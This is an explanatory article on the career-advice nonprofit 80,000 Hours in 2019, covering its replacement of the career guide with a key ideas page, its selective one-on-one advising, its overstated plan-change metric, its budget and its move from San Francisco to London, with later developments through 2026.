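# 80,000 Hours in 2019: the key ideas page, selective advising, a new measure of impact and the move to London

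## 80,000 Hours at the start of 2019 and its move from San Francisco to London

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do as much good as possible. Its name is roughly the number of hours in a working life. Its staff study which jobs do most to help solve the problems they consider most pressing, publish what they find, and help some readers get those jobs, many of which are in AI safety and AI policy. In 2019, the organisation replaced the career guide at the centre of its website, gave one-on-one advice to only a minority of the people who applied for it, discovered that it had overstated its impact, and moved its office from the San Francisco Bay Area to London.

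### From a talk in Oxford to a career-advice organisation

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder who ran the organisation for its first ten years, described its early history in an interview 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2022. As a student at Oxford, he heard the philosopher Toby Ord argue that the best charities may do a thousand times more good per pound than others. Todd promptly signed the pledge of Ord's group, Giving What We Can, to give away 10% of his income. He also reasoned that if charities differ that much, careers presumably do too.

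In February 2011 Todd and another Oxford philosopher, William MacAskill, gave a talk on which careers do the most good. Twenty to twenty-five people came. Todd thought perhaps six of them changed their careers completely, and one listener told MacAskill that somebody should start an organisation about this. Todd and MacAskill called it High Impact Careers, a name Todd hated. MacAskill had opened a philosophy paper by saying that a career lasts about 70,000 hours. A poetry professor Todd consulted thought 80,000 sounded better, and by the autumn the group was called 80,000 Hours.

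The early publicity emphasised "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the pay. The press loved the idea that a banker might do more good than a charity worker. People forgot Todd's half of the original talk, which had covered government, research and advocacy.

These ideas belong to effective altruism, which Peter Singer and William MacAskill describe in the *EA Handbook* as a community built around "aiming to do the most good that one can". 80,000 Hours became one of the main ways into that community. Its annual review for December 2018 cited a survey in which 25% of the people who got involved in 2018 had first heard of effective altruism through the organisation, up from 9% for 2016. Its recommendations therefore mattered to many more people than the few hundred it advised each year.

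By then 80,000 Hours put less emphasis on earning to give, because its staff thought the problems they cared about most were shorter of people with the right skills than of money. They had also adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Their top problem areas included the development of AI, the risk of catastrophic pandemics, improving decision-making in institutions, research into which global problems matter most, and growing effective altruism. Within these areas, the types of job they most wanted readers to enter were called "priority paths". These included AI policy, technical AI safety research, and operations management at organisations they rated highly.

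In these years, 80,000 Hours was not fully independent legally, but operated under the fiscal sponsorship of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an Oxford charity. It had developed as one of five largely autonomous teams inside CEA. When the other four merged in 2016, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2016) announced that 80,000 Hours would remain an autonomous organisation under CEA's sponsorship. 80,000 Hours set its own strategy and raised its own money, while CEA's operations team handled its accounts, payroll, legal compliance and immigration. 80,000 Hours paid about 30% of that team's costs. The arrangement continued for several years after 2019. 80,000 Hours has since spun out of Effective Ventures, as the parent charity was later named, into two legal entities with their own boards.

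### How a reader became a plan change

The oldest programme, the website's articles, drew 1.6 million unique visitors in 2018, about as many as the year before. The podcast grew much faster. It released 34 interviews in 2018 and went from 4,000 to 15,000 subscribers. People who started an episode typically heard more than half of it, even though many ran for two or three hours. A job board listed over 50 new vacancies a month and sent readers to employers' pages more than 5,000 times a month.

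Staff also advised 217 people one-on-one in 2018. One adviser specialised in AI policy as an experiment. Another staff member, Peter McIntyre, had moved full-time into headhunting, which meant looking for candidates for particular vacancies at organisations the team wanted to help. An early success was finding a new head of research operations for the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford.

Articles and podcasts were meant to tell readers about a path they had not considered, and a conversation was then meant to help the best-placed of them commit to it and meet people in the field. In a long appendix to the 2018 review, 80,000 Hours reported that almost all of its most valuable successes had involved some personal contact, either with its own team or with the wider community. It also took about a year for a newsletter subscriber to report any change of plans, and another two years on average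 for staff to record the most valuable changes as such.

80,000 Hours measured its success in "plan changes". A plan change was a shift in someone's career plans, due at least partly to 80,000 Hours, that the person expected to raise their impact. Staff rated each one 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 according to its counterfactual impact, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. They added up the ratings to get a yearly total, called "impact-adjusted significant plan changes", or IASPC. A rating of 100 usually meant that someone had moved into a promising position in a priority path. By the end of 2018 the organisation had recorded twenty changes with that rating, ten of them that year.

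One of 80,000 Hours' examples of this top group was a law student called Cullen. Cullen already knew about effective altruism and was considering either corporate law, to fund large donations, or legal work on prisons or the environment. In 2017 Cullen applied for advice. McIntyre, then an adviser, suggested that AI policy might be a good fit and introduced Cullen to several people in the field. Cullen went on to do an internship and then received a job offer from the Center for the Governance of AI, part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By the time of the review Cullen worked there part-time and intended to join OpenAI as a research scientist in AI policy after finishing at Harvard later in 2019. People in the field told 80,000 Hours that Cullen was among the most promising young researchers in long-term AI policy.

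Cullen put the chance of being on the same path without 80,000 Hours at under 5%. The staff suspected that this was too low, though they thought the change would be very valuable even if the true number were much higher. The chance is hard to estimate because the advice consisted of a suggestion and some introductions, and a Harvard law student interested in effective altruism might well have heard the same suggestion from somebody else a year or two later. 80,000 Hours tried to adjust for that possibility, by 80% or more in some cases and 20% or less in others, but during 2019 it came to think that it had generally adjusted too little.

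### A small team with large plans

The 80,000 Hours team grew from 9.3 to 12.6 full-time equivalents over 2018. Ten of the 12.6 were full-time staff, and the rest were freelancers' hours. Less than one full-time equivalent went into writing articles.

80,000 Hours planned to grow to about 25 staff in three years: ten on research and the website, ten advising or headhunting, and five in operations and management. (A more detailed estimate came to 27.) The staff based the plan on a guess that one adviser, given a year's supply of strong applicants, would eventually produce about 1,000 IASPC points. Ten advisers and headhunters would therefore produce about 10,000 a year, compared with roughly 2,000 in 2018. Each year of advising would take about 2.3 years of labour, including the work of colleagues who attracted the applicants and ran the office. The staff also assumed that the audience's total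 engagement would keep growing by 60% a year, which would quadruple it in three years.

Those inputs were uncertain. The estimate for a single adviser ran from 300 to 3,000 points, so the target had the same tenfold range. 80,000 Hours acknowledged this and named two likely ways the plan could fail. It might run out of strong applicants, or of people good enough to hire. It thought it could manage about five hires a year, since each of its five team leads could then recruit one person. Money was less of a worry because Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, had granted it $4.8 million over two years.

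Growth soon slowed. According to Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, the goal for 2020 was a net gain of only 2.5 full-time equivalents, to leave time for improving the existing programmes. The team missed this goal, counting only one hire that year. In *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours' public list of its errors, it attributed the shortfall partly to giving recruitment too little priority and partly to looking for the wrong candidates. Todd now puts the organisation's size at over 50 staff.

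80,000 Hours prepared its annual review of 2019 in November of that year and published it in April 2020. When it announced the review, it explained that it had waited to hear from some of its largest donors so that everyone else would know the funding situation before it asked them for support. It had done the same a year earlier, when it wrote a review in December 2018 and published it the following May. Most claims in the 2019 review therefore describe the organisation's position in November 2019.

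### The move to London

80,000 Hours moved to London from the San Francisco Bay Area, having left the UK in 2016. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki page *The SF Bay Area*, the organisation announced that earlier move in May 2016 and completed it in October.

Around the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours told subscribers to its updates mailing list that it intended to move back to London. It explained why in the appendix to its 2018 review, under the heading of mistakes. The team had expected hiring to be better in America, but over two years it had not been "obviously better". The team also thought it should probably have given more weight in 2016 to where its senior staff wanted to live in the long term. It had looked into keeping an office in each city and concluded that this would be a bad idea, which seems reasonable for a team of about a dozen.

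Hiring is a weaker reason for the move than it looks. According to the same appendix, recruitment in the Bay Area beat expectations in 2018, and the team was very pleased with its two full-time hires. The complaint was only that America had shown no clear advantage over Britain, and a handful of hires could hardly have shown a difference either way. The preferences of the senior staff look like a stronger reason, because an organisation this small depends heavily on a few people staying for years.

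80,000 Hours did not list the cost of living among its reasons for the move, although it had complained about it before. A year after arriving in San Francisco, it noted that its salaries did not easily cover living near a downtown office, and that rents were rising by around 10% a year. *CEA's 2019 Annual Review Appendix* reports that its parent, the Centre for Effective Altruism, also decided to close its office in Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco, to save money and time and because more of its staff now worked in the UK.

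80,000 Hours wrote that it "may have made a mistake" in moving to San Francisco, and it kept the hedge when it copied the point into its public list of errors. The hedge seems right, because the team reported many benefits from its time in the Bay Area, and a decision to return does not prove that the original decision was bad given what people knew in 2016. It more clearly regretted asking the question about two offices so late. Finding a long-term office in San Francisco had been one of Todd's major projects for 2018, and the organisation had come close to signing a lease before it decided to move to London. Todd thought the time spent on the search might have been enough to publish several more articles.

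The new office came quickly. 80,000 Hours started renting in London in March 2019 and moved in within about three months of starting to look. It was not cheap, as the budget in the 2018 appendix makes plain:

| | 2018 (estimate) | 2019 (budget) | Increase | Share of total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | $957,159 | $1,522,885 | $565,726 | 37% |
| Office and country moving expenses | $0 | $303,869 | $303,869 | 20% |
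| Office rent, supplies, utilities and services | $119,090 | $387,251 | $268,161 | 17% |
| Contribution to CEA's operations | $90,000 | $210,400 | $120,400 | 8% |
| Computer software and hardware | $15,797 | $132,013 | $116,216 | 8% |
| Everything else | $173,875 | $332,749 | $158,874 | 10% |
| Total | $1,355,921 | $2,889,167 | $1,533,246 | 100% |

Moving and office costs account for $572,030 of the planned increase, or 37%. Pay and benefits account for slightly less, though the organisation was taking on staff and had raised average salaries and health benefits by about 20%. The table leaves out a £217,500 London office deposit, which 80,000 Hours expected to get back.

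The change of country does not account for the full 37%. The team had meant to set up a proper long-term office in 2018 anyway, and a San Francisco lease would also have raised rent. But legal and immigration costs, which the table includes in "everything else", were to rise from $4,530 to $55,758 in a year when several staff needed visas. The $303,869 for moving was a one-off cost, with nothing budgeted for it in 2020. The office's running costs would continue, and were due to rise again in 2020, to $584,974. These are all planned figures, so actual spending may have differed.

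The team expected the move to take several weeks of each staff member's time, and several months for Todd and the operations staff. Todd ended up overseeing the London search, the lease negotiations and the fitting-out himself. 80,000 Hours later estimated that this took him perhaps 200 hours, or five full working weeks, and concluded that he should have delegated it. Delegating would have been slower and might have produced a somewhat worse office, but Todd found the work distracting and rather demotivating. He was also the main author of the career guide's replacement, which was already running late.

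## The key ideas page and the emphasis on AI careers

Todd was trying to replace the career guide from 2016, a series of articles that 80,000 Hours had also made into a book. Most of the website's traffic still ended up at the guide, but the staff thought it appealed to the wrong readers and gave some of them the wrong advice.

### What was wrong with the career guide

80,000 Hours set out its complaints about the guide in the appendix to its 2018 review. It most wanted to advise people who could start work on something like AI safety or AI policy almost immediately, and who were probably between 25 and 35, but the guide was better suited to university students. In interviews, the kind of people the team hoped to attract complained that the site's advice was too simple and not rigorous enough. The guide also opened with articles on job satisfaction and giving away 10% of one's income. The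 staff thought it should probably have opened with how to choose a problem, the risk of human extinction, or longtermism.

Page views suggest that the order mattered. In 2018, part 1 of the guide, on job satisfaction, had 189,180 views. Part 5, on the world's biggest problems, had 105,663, and part 6, on the highest-impact jobs, had 72,946, though these were the articles 80,000 Hours cared about most. Many people landed on part 1 from outside the site, so we can't infer from these figures how many gave up partway through.

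The guide also misstated the staff's views on career capital, meaning the skills, credentials and connections that put people in a better position to do good later. It encouraged readers to build career capital early, and some of the most enthusiastic concluded that they should go into consulting, software engineering or tech start-ups. According to its list of mistakes, 80,000 Hours thought by December 2017 that these were rarely the best early jobs for people who wanted to work on its top problems, and that most of them should go straight into a priority path, or perhaps to graduate school.

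The argument depends on how widely useful a person's career capital needs to be. Two years at a consultancy teach skills that are useful in many jobs, which helps somebody who has no idea what to do next. But somebody who has settled on AI policy will usually learn more of what they need, and meet more of the right people, in a junior AI policy job. They may also do some good in the meantime.

Another of the staff's reasons held up less well. In 2017 they believed that some priority paths needed people so urgently that a good recruit now was worth much more than the same recruit a few years later. During 2018 they found reasons to doubt this, and by the end of the year they took seriously the possibility that waiting did little harm or was even an advantage. That should have made a few years in consulting seem less of a drawback, but the advice still moved further towards entering a priority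 path directly.

80,000 Hours was slow to tell its readers about any of this. It planned a clarifying article for January 2018 and drafted two long ones during the year, but published neither because Todd had too little time to write. When somebody criticised the old article on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, 80,000 Hours agreed and put a warning at the top, a year later than it thought it should have. A career quiz from 2015, which tended to recommend consulting and tech entrepreneurship, was still the third most viewed page on the site in 2018, although the team had removed most of the links to it. It stayed up until 2020.

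By late 2019 the newer view was easier to find. *EA Organization Updates* (2019), a monthly round-up, lists an item on management consulting in which 80,000 Hours advises readers to consider entering priority paths directly, among other options.

### A summary in place of a series

80,000 Hours had planned to replace the guide with a "key ideas" series of in-depth articles, and had drafted about half of it by the end of 2018. That autumn the staff realised that a summary with links to existing articles would be good enough to replace the guide right away, before they finished the series, and might introduce the advice better than a long series would.

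80,000 Hours counted it as a mistake not to have thought of this sooner. It believed that doing so could have fixed the site's main problem a year earlier and perhaps attracted hundreds more strong applicants for one-on-one advice. The hope of extra applicants looks optimistic, since advising was already full and closed to new applications for most of 2018.

The summary appeared in April 2019. On 1 May the organisation posted *Using your career to help solve the world's most pressing problems* from its forum account (80000_Hours, 2019), telling readers to allow at least an hour for the summary, and perhaps a weekend to think about it and follow the links. It reasoned that if a career lasts 80,000 hours, making it 1% better is in theory worth up to 800 hours of planning.

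The page began with the moral and big-picture views behind the advice. It then presented a selection of neglected global problems that the staff thought especially pressing, and suggested career paths that help with them. The next part covered career strategy that applies whatever problem a person works on. For the full series, the team had been drafting articles on how to weigh career capital and how much to explore before settling on a path. The page ended with a process for making a plan that takes account of the reader's own strengths and priorities.

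This nearly reversed the order of the old guide, which began with the reader's own satisfaction and did not turn to the world's problems until part 5. The new order was more candid because the recommendations depended on the philosophy. It was also harder for newcomers, who had to follow an argument about ethics before they reached anything about themselves.

In the same month, the team removed a prominent appeal to join the newsletter from the homepage. 80,000 Hours later explained that staff thought the appeal mainly attracted people who weren't very interested, while annoying other visitors and making the organisation look worse. They expected sign-ups to fall and saw them drop by about 40%, but for about eight months they did not check whether the subscribers they were losing were less interested.

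In November 2019 they found that people who had joined through the appeal opened the emails about as often as everyone else, and restored the appeal that month. The list had gained just over 60,000 subscribers in 2018, or about 5,000 a month, so a 40% drop for eight months would mean roughly 16,000 fewer sign-ups. The loss also made the organisation's impact harder to measure. People who change their plans because of 80,000 Hours are much more likely to fill in its impact survey if they receive the newsletter, and appeals on the podcast were a poor substitute.

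### AI's place in the advice

Risks from AI have been at the top of 80,000 Hours' list of pressing problems since 2016. By 2018, two of its priority paths, AI policy and technical AI safety research, addressed these risks, and the staff were still trying to work out who should go into each.

80,000 Hours surveyed 134 people in the community about what stopped them from entering AI policy. The most common barrier was not knowing enough about the specific options open to them, followed by a lack of qualifications and money. An article on how to get into AI policy therefore made sense, but progress on it was slow. 80,000 Hours reported that whenever it tried to write publicly about the field, it ran into controversy over how to describe it. It concluded that it had perhaps invested too heavily before the field's pioneers had worked out how to describe their own field.

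The advice on technical AI safety research changed while people were acting on it. In early 2018, some leading figures in the field told the staff that people should pursue it only if they could get into one of the world's top three or so machine learning PhD programmes. The organisation's published career review later suggested a top-ten programme instead. The staff said they were still unsure which was right.

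People the team had advised in 2017 were still following older recommendations, but 80,000 Hours was not confident enough in its new bar to tell them to change course. It was somewhat reassured that a machine learning degree is also good preparation for AI policy, engineering or earning to give. It also said that its profile of AI safety research had become "significantly out of date", even though the profile was among its most important articles for changing people's plans. In 2020, a reader on the EA Forum asked about the equally important article on AI as a problem. Todd replied that updating it was a top priority but might take a while, because the organisation had only one full-time writer.

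### Lost general advice and the "bait and switch"

Some readers who had liked the old guide found plenty of information on the new page about problems and jobs, but less help with making a plan or getting hired. Todd largely agreed. When 80,000 Hours released a long career planning process in 2020, he wrote that the key ideas page had emphasised specific problems and paths over general advice, and that he had always meant to cover both.

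The planning process starts with a person's ultimate goals. They then choose a problem, long-term paths, a strategy and a next job, before working out back-up options, how to investigate their biggest uncertainties and how to put the plan into action. The process works for any cause. Todd also used it to revise some of the earlier advice. He treated getting good at something useful as a possible long-term strategy in its own right, and advised readers to work forwards from their unusual opportunities as well as backwards from the world's problems. The main complaint about the first version was its length, and the team later added a three-page summary and a weekly course.

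A more serious accusation was that 80,000 Hours attracted people with an open question about how to do good and then steered them towards AI. The accusation came up in April 2020, when 80,000 Hours published a post on what it would and wouldn't provide. A former community organiser, posting as weeatquince, described people who felt that effective altruism had pulled a "bait and switch" on them. One person who wanted career coaching had "read between the lines and pretended to be super interested in AI". The organiser had also felt that an 80,000 Hours adviser had a hidden agenda to push AI.

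Todd sympathised, and replied that this was one reason for being much more open about the organisation's views on the key ideas page, so that readers would know from the start what the staff believed and would not feel tricked later. He thought that promoting causes the staff did not consider top priorities would itself mislead people. It would also stretch the team further, when it had about 14 staff for six priority areas. He preferred that people who prioritised global poverty or animal welfare run career services for those causes.

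The organiser was not persuaded, arguing that civil servants give ministers impartial advice despite having political views, and that the staff of local groups and the Centre for Effective Altruism do something similar. Todd answered that 80,000 Hours existed to help others as much as possible, which required it to choose between causes. He thought the trouble came from mixing that approach with serving the whole community. He admitted that the organisation had sometimes presented itself as a more general source of advice than it was. Michelle Hutchinson, one of its advisers, added that they had been too prescriptive in the past.

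I think Todd was right that openness is the best protection against a bait and switch, but it only works where readers see it. Another commenter pointed out that the homepage still promised help with "the world's most pressing problems" and did not mention longtermism. Openness also doesn't help with the person who feigned an interest in AI. If anything, it makes it clearer to applicants what to feign when a scarce service favours people heading for particular jobs.

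### How much did readers overestimate the focus on AI?

A November 2019 post on the EA Forum exaggerated when it described 80,000 Hours as having "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety". By April 2020 the podcast had released seven interviews about international development and five about animal welfare and factory farming, and the job board listed 110 jobs in global health. 80,000 Hours said that it put about 20% of its effort into roles and problems beyond its priorities and the other 80% into priority paths and priority problems, but it did not say how much of that 80% went to AI. It had no plans for detailed new articles on global health or animal welfare.

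In early 2020 Brenton Mayer, who ran the organisation's internal systems, tried to find out how far readers had misunderstood its views on AI. He asked several highly engaged members of the community how important they thought 80,000 Hours considered AI, then asked the staff how important they considered it. According to 80,000 Hours, the community members thought the staff valued AI careers two to five times more, relative to other longtermist priorities, than the staff really did. For example, if the staff thought a job in AI was worth twice as much as a similar one in preventing pandemics, the community members would have guessed four to ten times as much. They also overestimated the share of the community's labour that 80,000 Hours wanted to go into AI, by a factor of about two.

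This was an informal poll of a few people, so the exact multiples don't deserve much weight. But the respondents followed the organisation closely and might have been expected to know its views. 80,000 Hours concluded that it had given the wrong impression from about 2017 to 2019. The misunderstanding therefore predated the key ideas page, which had not cleared it up after nearly a year.

The staff decided against remedying the problem with a blunt announcement that most effective altruists should not work on AI, because an earlier post of that kind had put people off earning to give far more than they intended. Instead they published broader lists of problems and career paths, which Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, promoted on Facebook and the EA Forum. They also released an interview with the researcher Ben Garfinkel that covered doubts about the community's focus on AI. By July 2022 they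 thought their recent articles were more likely to understate how much AI mattered to them than to overstate it.

### The guide's return and the turn to AGI

80,000 Hours brought the career guide back in 2023. When it stopped promoting the guide in 2019, it expected people to spend less time on the site but hoped that the more serious key ideas would suit those most likely to change careers. 80,000 Hours explained that reading time had fallen more than expected. Contrary to its hopes, people in its user survey who had changed careers were also more likely to have found and used the old guide, which had stayed on the site.

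The survey can't prove that the guide caused more career changes, since people eager to change careers probably read more of everything. But it is evidence against the assumption behind the switch, which was that a less popular text would at least work better on the readers who mattered. The newsletter mistake had involved a similar assumption about which readers were worth having.

The new edition kept the old structure and tone, and again opened with what makes a dream job. Its content was closer to the staff's current views and more open about their focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. It also dropped the claim that failing to build transferable career capital is a mistake, and included advice to get good at something useful. The key ideas became an "advanced series". 80,000 Hours (2025) reports that newsletter sign-ups were 212% higher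 in the first month after the launch than in the month before, and that total weekly reading time rose by about 30% over six months. The organisation was also spending heavily on advertising in these years, which may explain some of the growth.

In early 2025, 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus, announcing that it would put its active effort into helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The staff thought it might plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier, and that there was limited time to influence it before laws and norms became fixed. They did not have enough writers to cover AI well and everything else too.

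Older articles on other causes would stay online but get less promotion, and new ones would have to meet a much higher standard. The job board would keep listing jobs outside AI, though more selectively. Work on pandemics or nuclear weapons could still qualify if it was relevant to a world with advanced AI. 80,000 Hours also repeated that not everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI.

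One critic, Rocky, welcomed the new project but wanted it to have a separate name. Rocky argued that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building trust and a prominent website as an adviser on many causes, and that smaller groups could not quickly replace it. A member of staff replied that they had considered a separate site and might still create one. They added that the existing site did not reflect how urgent they thought AI was, and that they wanted to be honest about it. Todd had defended the key ideas page in much the same way in 2020, but the narrow focus critics had alleged in 2019 was now much closer to the truth.

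The website still covers problems other than AI. In September 2026, the menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* listed "AI careers" next to the career guide. The core problems in the menu began with loss of control and extreme concentration of power, but also included factory farming, global health and climate change. The organisation had arranged for Penguin Random House to publish the career guide as a book, with release planned for mid-2026.

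80,000 Hours has also begun to address people who will never change jobs. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) says it is "fantastic" if readers can work on the problem full-time, but accepts that most can't and suggests projects they can help with anyway. He argues that most people in the US, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that governments will not act until voters care about it much more.

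## Who got one-on-one advice, and why so few

80,000 Hours advised about 200 people one-on-one in 2018 and about 200 more in 2019, while thousands asked for advice. Staff mostly chose people who might soon be able to enter a priority path.

### From application to follow-up

In November 2017 the wait for advice suddenly grew to more than six weeks, and the team closed applications. For most of 2018 people could only join a waiting list, and staff invited some of those on it to apply. The list still existed at the end of 2019.

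Staff looked for "tier 1" applicants, roughly the top 20% judged by their chances of entering a priority path, their focus on social impact, and how much advice could help them. 80,000 Hours gave the example of someone who had studied a quantitative subject at a top-20 university, become interested in AI safety through the website, and wanted advice and contacts to enter the field. Another was a doctor wondering whether to leave medicine or move into public health. Some of the people advised in 2018 were much further along in their careers. Todd mentioned an economics postdoc and two tenured professors.

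Some of the best-qualified applicants needed advice less than others did. Michelle Hutchinson, the head of advising, took questions on the EA Forum in December 2019. She said in *How do you decide who to advise?* (Hutchinson, 2019) that she looked for people who could fill the most important skill gaps and people she could help most. The second group tended not to know other effective altruists in person, because those who did had often heard her advice already. Vaidehi, in *Excerpts from Michelle Hutchinsons' 80K Podcast on Advising*, described the typical advisee as fairly early in their career, possibly underconfident and unsure what to do, but well suited to at least one priority cause.

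Applicants who were selected filled in a preparation document about which options they were considering and why, which roles suited them, and what they were most uncertain about. Hutchinson often checked the job board for vacancies that matched the person's background before their single call, which lasted about 45 minutes. They might discuss which problems to work on, options the person had missed, or what to do next. The adviser followed up by email and could also introduce the person to people in the field. By 2020, the whole process, including selection, took three to four hours of staff time per person.

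Hutchinson had looked through the largest past plan changes to see which parts of advising had mattered. Recommending particular resources and giving encouragement stood out. Encouragement could mean telling someone that an unconventional plan was sensible, or that they should apply for a job they thought was beyond them. Introductions were also useful, but only when the staff knew the right person. Discussing which cause to work on helped less than she had expected, perhaps because a few minutes is too short for that question.

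Hutchinson also thought that much of the benefit came from people thinking seriously about their careers. Some reported that filling in the preparation document was useful in itself. She suggested that people could get quite a bit of the same benefit by writing down their thoughts and discussing them with a friend. This is encouraging for rejected applicants, but it makes the programme harder to evaluate because, as she acknowledged, even the person advised probably can't tell whether they would have made the same plan alone.

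### How many strong applicants were there?

More than 3,800 people joined the waiting list in 2018, although 80,000 Hours barely promoted it. Staff invited 2,098 of them to apply, and about 480 (23%) did. Staff marked about 77 of those applications (16%) as tier 1.

So at most about a third of the roughly 217 people advised that year (the team's own counts range from 211 to 223) were tier 1 applicants from the waiting list. Others probably came from the 2017 backlog, which included people the team had promised to advise under criteria it no longer used. About a third of tier 1 applicants came through other routes, such as referrals.

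These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that the programme was turning away plenty of excellent people. Todd estimated that around 10% of the people on the waiting list were tier 1, but the 2,098 invitations produced only 77 tier 1 applicants, or under 4%. At that rate, the team would have had to invite about 8,000 people to find 300 tier 1 applicants, the number it thought one adviser could see in a year.

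The true supply of tier 1 applicants was probably larger. People lose interest while they wait, and some of the 77% who never applied may have been strong candidates. The team also had not advertised the service to the 210,000 people on Todd's newsletter list. There were too few advisers, but keeping several new ones busy with tier 1 applicants would have required a lot of promotion first.

### Why capacity did not grow

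80,000 Hours had meant to do more advising in 2018, but it unexpectedly lost a member of the advising team for over six months, and its AI policy specialist decided to spend more time on research and writing. Recruitment also took longer than planned, and Hutchinson started only near the end of the year.

In early 2019 the organisation had two advisers and wanted two more. One candidate had accepted an offer by April but would not start until late in the year. Only senior staff could hire and train new people, and they were often the people who advised, wrote articles or ran programmes. Todd expected recruiting even one person a year to take about 20% of a team lead's time. He forecast that the team would advise between 100 and 400 people in 2019, with the lower figure more likely if it put hiring first.

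80,000 Hours had two advisers, but one doing little else could have handled the whole programme in both 2018 and 2019. The organisation recorded 560 hours of advising in 2018, including selection, preparation and follow-up, and estimated that a full-time adviser could provide about 900 hours a year. In 2019, advising 200 people for three to four hours each would have taken 600 to 800 hours. The staff spent much of their remaining time on management, recruitment and writing.

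Hutchinson also wanted to know which parts of advising were most valuable before building a larger team, since the answer would determine whether to hire specialists or generalists. In April 2020, 80,000 Hours could speak to only about 20% of applicants.

### What another adviser would achieve

80,000 Hours started its case for expansion from those 900 hours, enough to advise 300 tier 1 applicants for three hours each. It calculated that its advising in 2014–2016 had produced 1.9 IASPC points per hour, which would give a new adviser 1,710 points a year. That might mean eight plan changes rated 100 and fifty rated 10. The staff doubted that advising would remain that productive, so they used a lower estimate of 1,000 points, the figure on which they based their plan to grow to 25 staff. They estimated the full cost of a new adviser, including colleagues' time, at about $350,000 a year.

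However, a table elsewhere in the same document gives a lower rate for the same years:

| People advised in | Number | Hours spent | Changes rated 100 so far | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | 267 | 596 | 4 | 1.3 |
| June–December 2017 | 278 | 889 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 2018 | 219 | 560 | 1 | 0.4 |

At 1.3 points per hour, 900 hours yield about 1,170 points. The estimate of 1,000 is still possible, but it now includes a discount of only about 15% for past luck, compared with about 40% in the original calculation.

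Even the 1.3 is shaky, because the forecast for a future adviser depended on how four people's careers had turned out. To estimate the total for 2014–2016, 80,000 Hours took the four people rated 100, assumed that such changes made up 70% of the total, as they had historically, and worked backwards instead of adding up everyone's plan changes.

The table also gives advising full credit for changes that the website and the rest of the organisation helped cause. To isolate the effect of advising, 80,000 Hours suggested dividing by two or three, which would leave roughly 400 to 600 points a year. The undivided figure is reasonable if the costs include the staff who find the applicants, as the $350,000 does. But Todd also argued that another adviser would cost less in the short run, because the team already had more good applicants than it could advise. That lower cost should be compared with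 the divided figure.

The rate in the last column falls partly because people advised more recently had had less time to change their plans. People took 1.2 years on average to go from receiving advice to a rating of 100, and some took more than three, so most of those advised in 2018 had not had time to reach that rating. Staff saw no clear trend when they compared groups after equal periods, though their records allowed this only from summer 2017. The share of people making a change rated 10 within six months might have dropped by as much as 24%, but the numbers were small.

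By the organisation's own valuations, another adviser still looked worthwhile. Even 400 points equals two or three changes rated 100, and the donors and researchers 80,000 Hours consulted typically valued each of those at $1 million or more. The arithmetic errors therefore matter less than whether the changes were worth that much and whether the advice caused them. 80,000 Hours dropped the points system in 2019 after finding that it overstated how much the advice had caused the changes.

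A commenter on Hutchinson's thread proposed a better test, a randomized trial. More people wanted advice than could get it, so 80,000 Hours could choose at random among suitable applicants and compare those it advised with those it did not. Hutchinson did not know the details but thought colleagues had considered working with academics on such studies. A trial would have needed years and many participants to detect a few very large career changes, but it could have shown much sooner whether advice led more people to apply for different jobs.

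### Specialists and headhunters

80,000 Hours was also testing two alternatives to general advice. Niel Bowerman, its AI policy specialist, advised 46 people in 2018 and ran the survey on barriers to entering the field. 80,000 Hours thought that experienced professionals could make more valuable career changes, but that a generalist knew too little about their work to help them.

In early results from 2018, specialist and ordinary advising both produced 0.3 points per hour under the original points system. The specialist led by 0.7 to 0.4 under updated weightings, which gave more credit to the biggest changes, but with 46 people, one or two good outcomes could explain the gap. 80,000 Hours judged specialist advice to be somewhere between equally good and a fair bit better, and thought it might be many times better in the long run. It also concluded that interviewing experts might have been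 a better use of time than the survey.

At the end of 2019, Hutchinson was still undecided. Some advisees wished their adviser knew more about their field, but many were comparing several fields and wanted to discuss them all.

Headhunting could fill senior jobs, and 80,000 Hours could hire professional recruiters to do it even if they lacked deep knowledge of effective altruism. The programme scored 0.55 points per hour in the second half of 2018, but about five months of work had produced only one or two plan changes.

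80,000 Hours initially hoped that headhunting would outperform advising. It merged the two programmes in 2020 because they had begun to overlap, then paused headhunting in January 2021, when the data suggested that headhunting was less cost-effective. It restarted headhunting in 2023 under the name "sourcing" and limited it to giving employers lists of candidates. By September 2025, 80,000 Hours had carried out 491 searches and knew of 24 placements in which its help had made some difference.

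### Whom 80,000 Hours chose to serve

In its April 2020 post about services, 80,000 Hours also said it would devote at least half its effort to helping English speakers aged 20 to 35 with at least a 5% chance of succeeding in a priority path. About 30% would go to other ways of tackling its priority problems, or problems that might become priorities, and the remaining 20% to wider causes.

A 5% chance was a lower bar than many readers imagined. The organisation pointed out that AI policy included junior government jobs, and that about half the staff of effective altruist organisations had not attended a top-20 university. The split described the organisation's work as a whole, but almost all the people it advised one-on-one would come from the first group. Somebody interested in global health could therefore find podcast episodes and job listings but was unlikely to get a call.

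In the statement, 80,000 Hours listed the people it would leave to others, including those under 20 or over 35, those who needed advice in other languages, those who wanted to donate or campaign without changing jobs, and anyone whose best option lay outside the priority paths or close alternatives. Todd added in the comments that one-on-one advice was among the biggest gaps, because his team could not speak to everybody worth helping.

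Critics had already complained that the focus on very competitive jobs demoralised everyone else. 80,000 Hours took this seriously but could not tell how many readers felt demoralised, since people who answered its impact survey overwhelmingly found its content motivating. The survey is weak evidence against the complaint, because readers who had given up on the organisation were unlikely to fill it in. 80,000 Hours promised to be clearer about its intended audience and considered writing more about less competitive careers.

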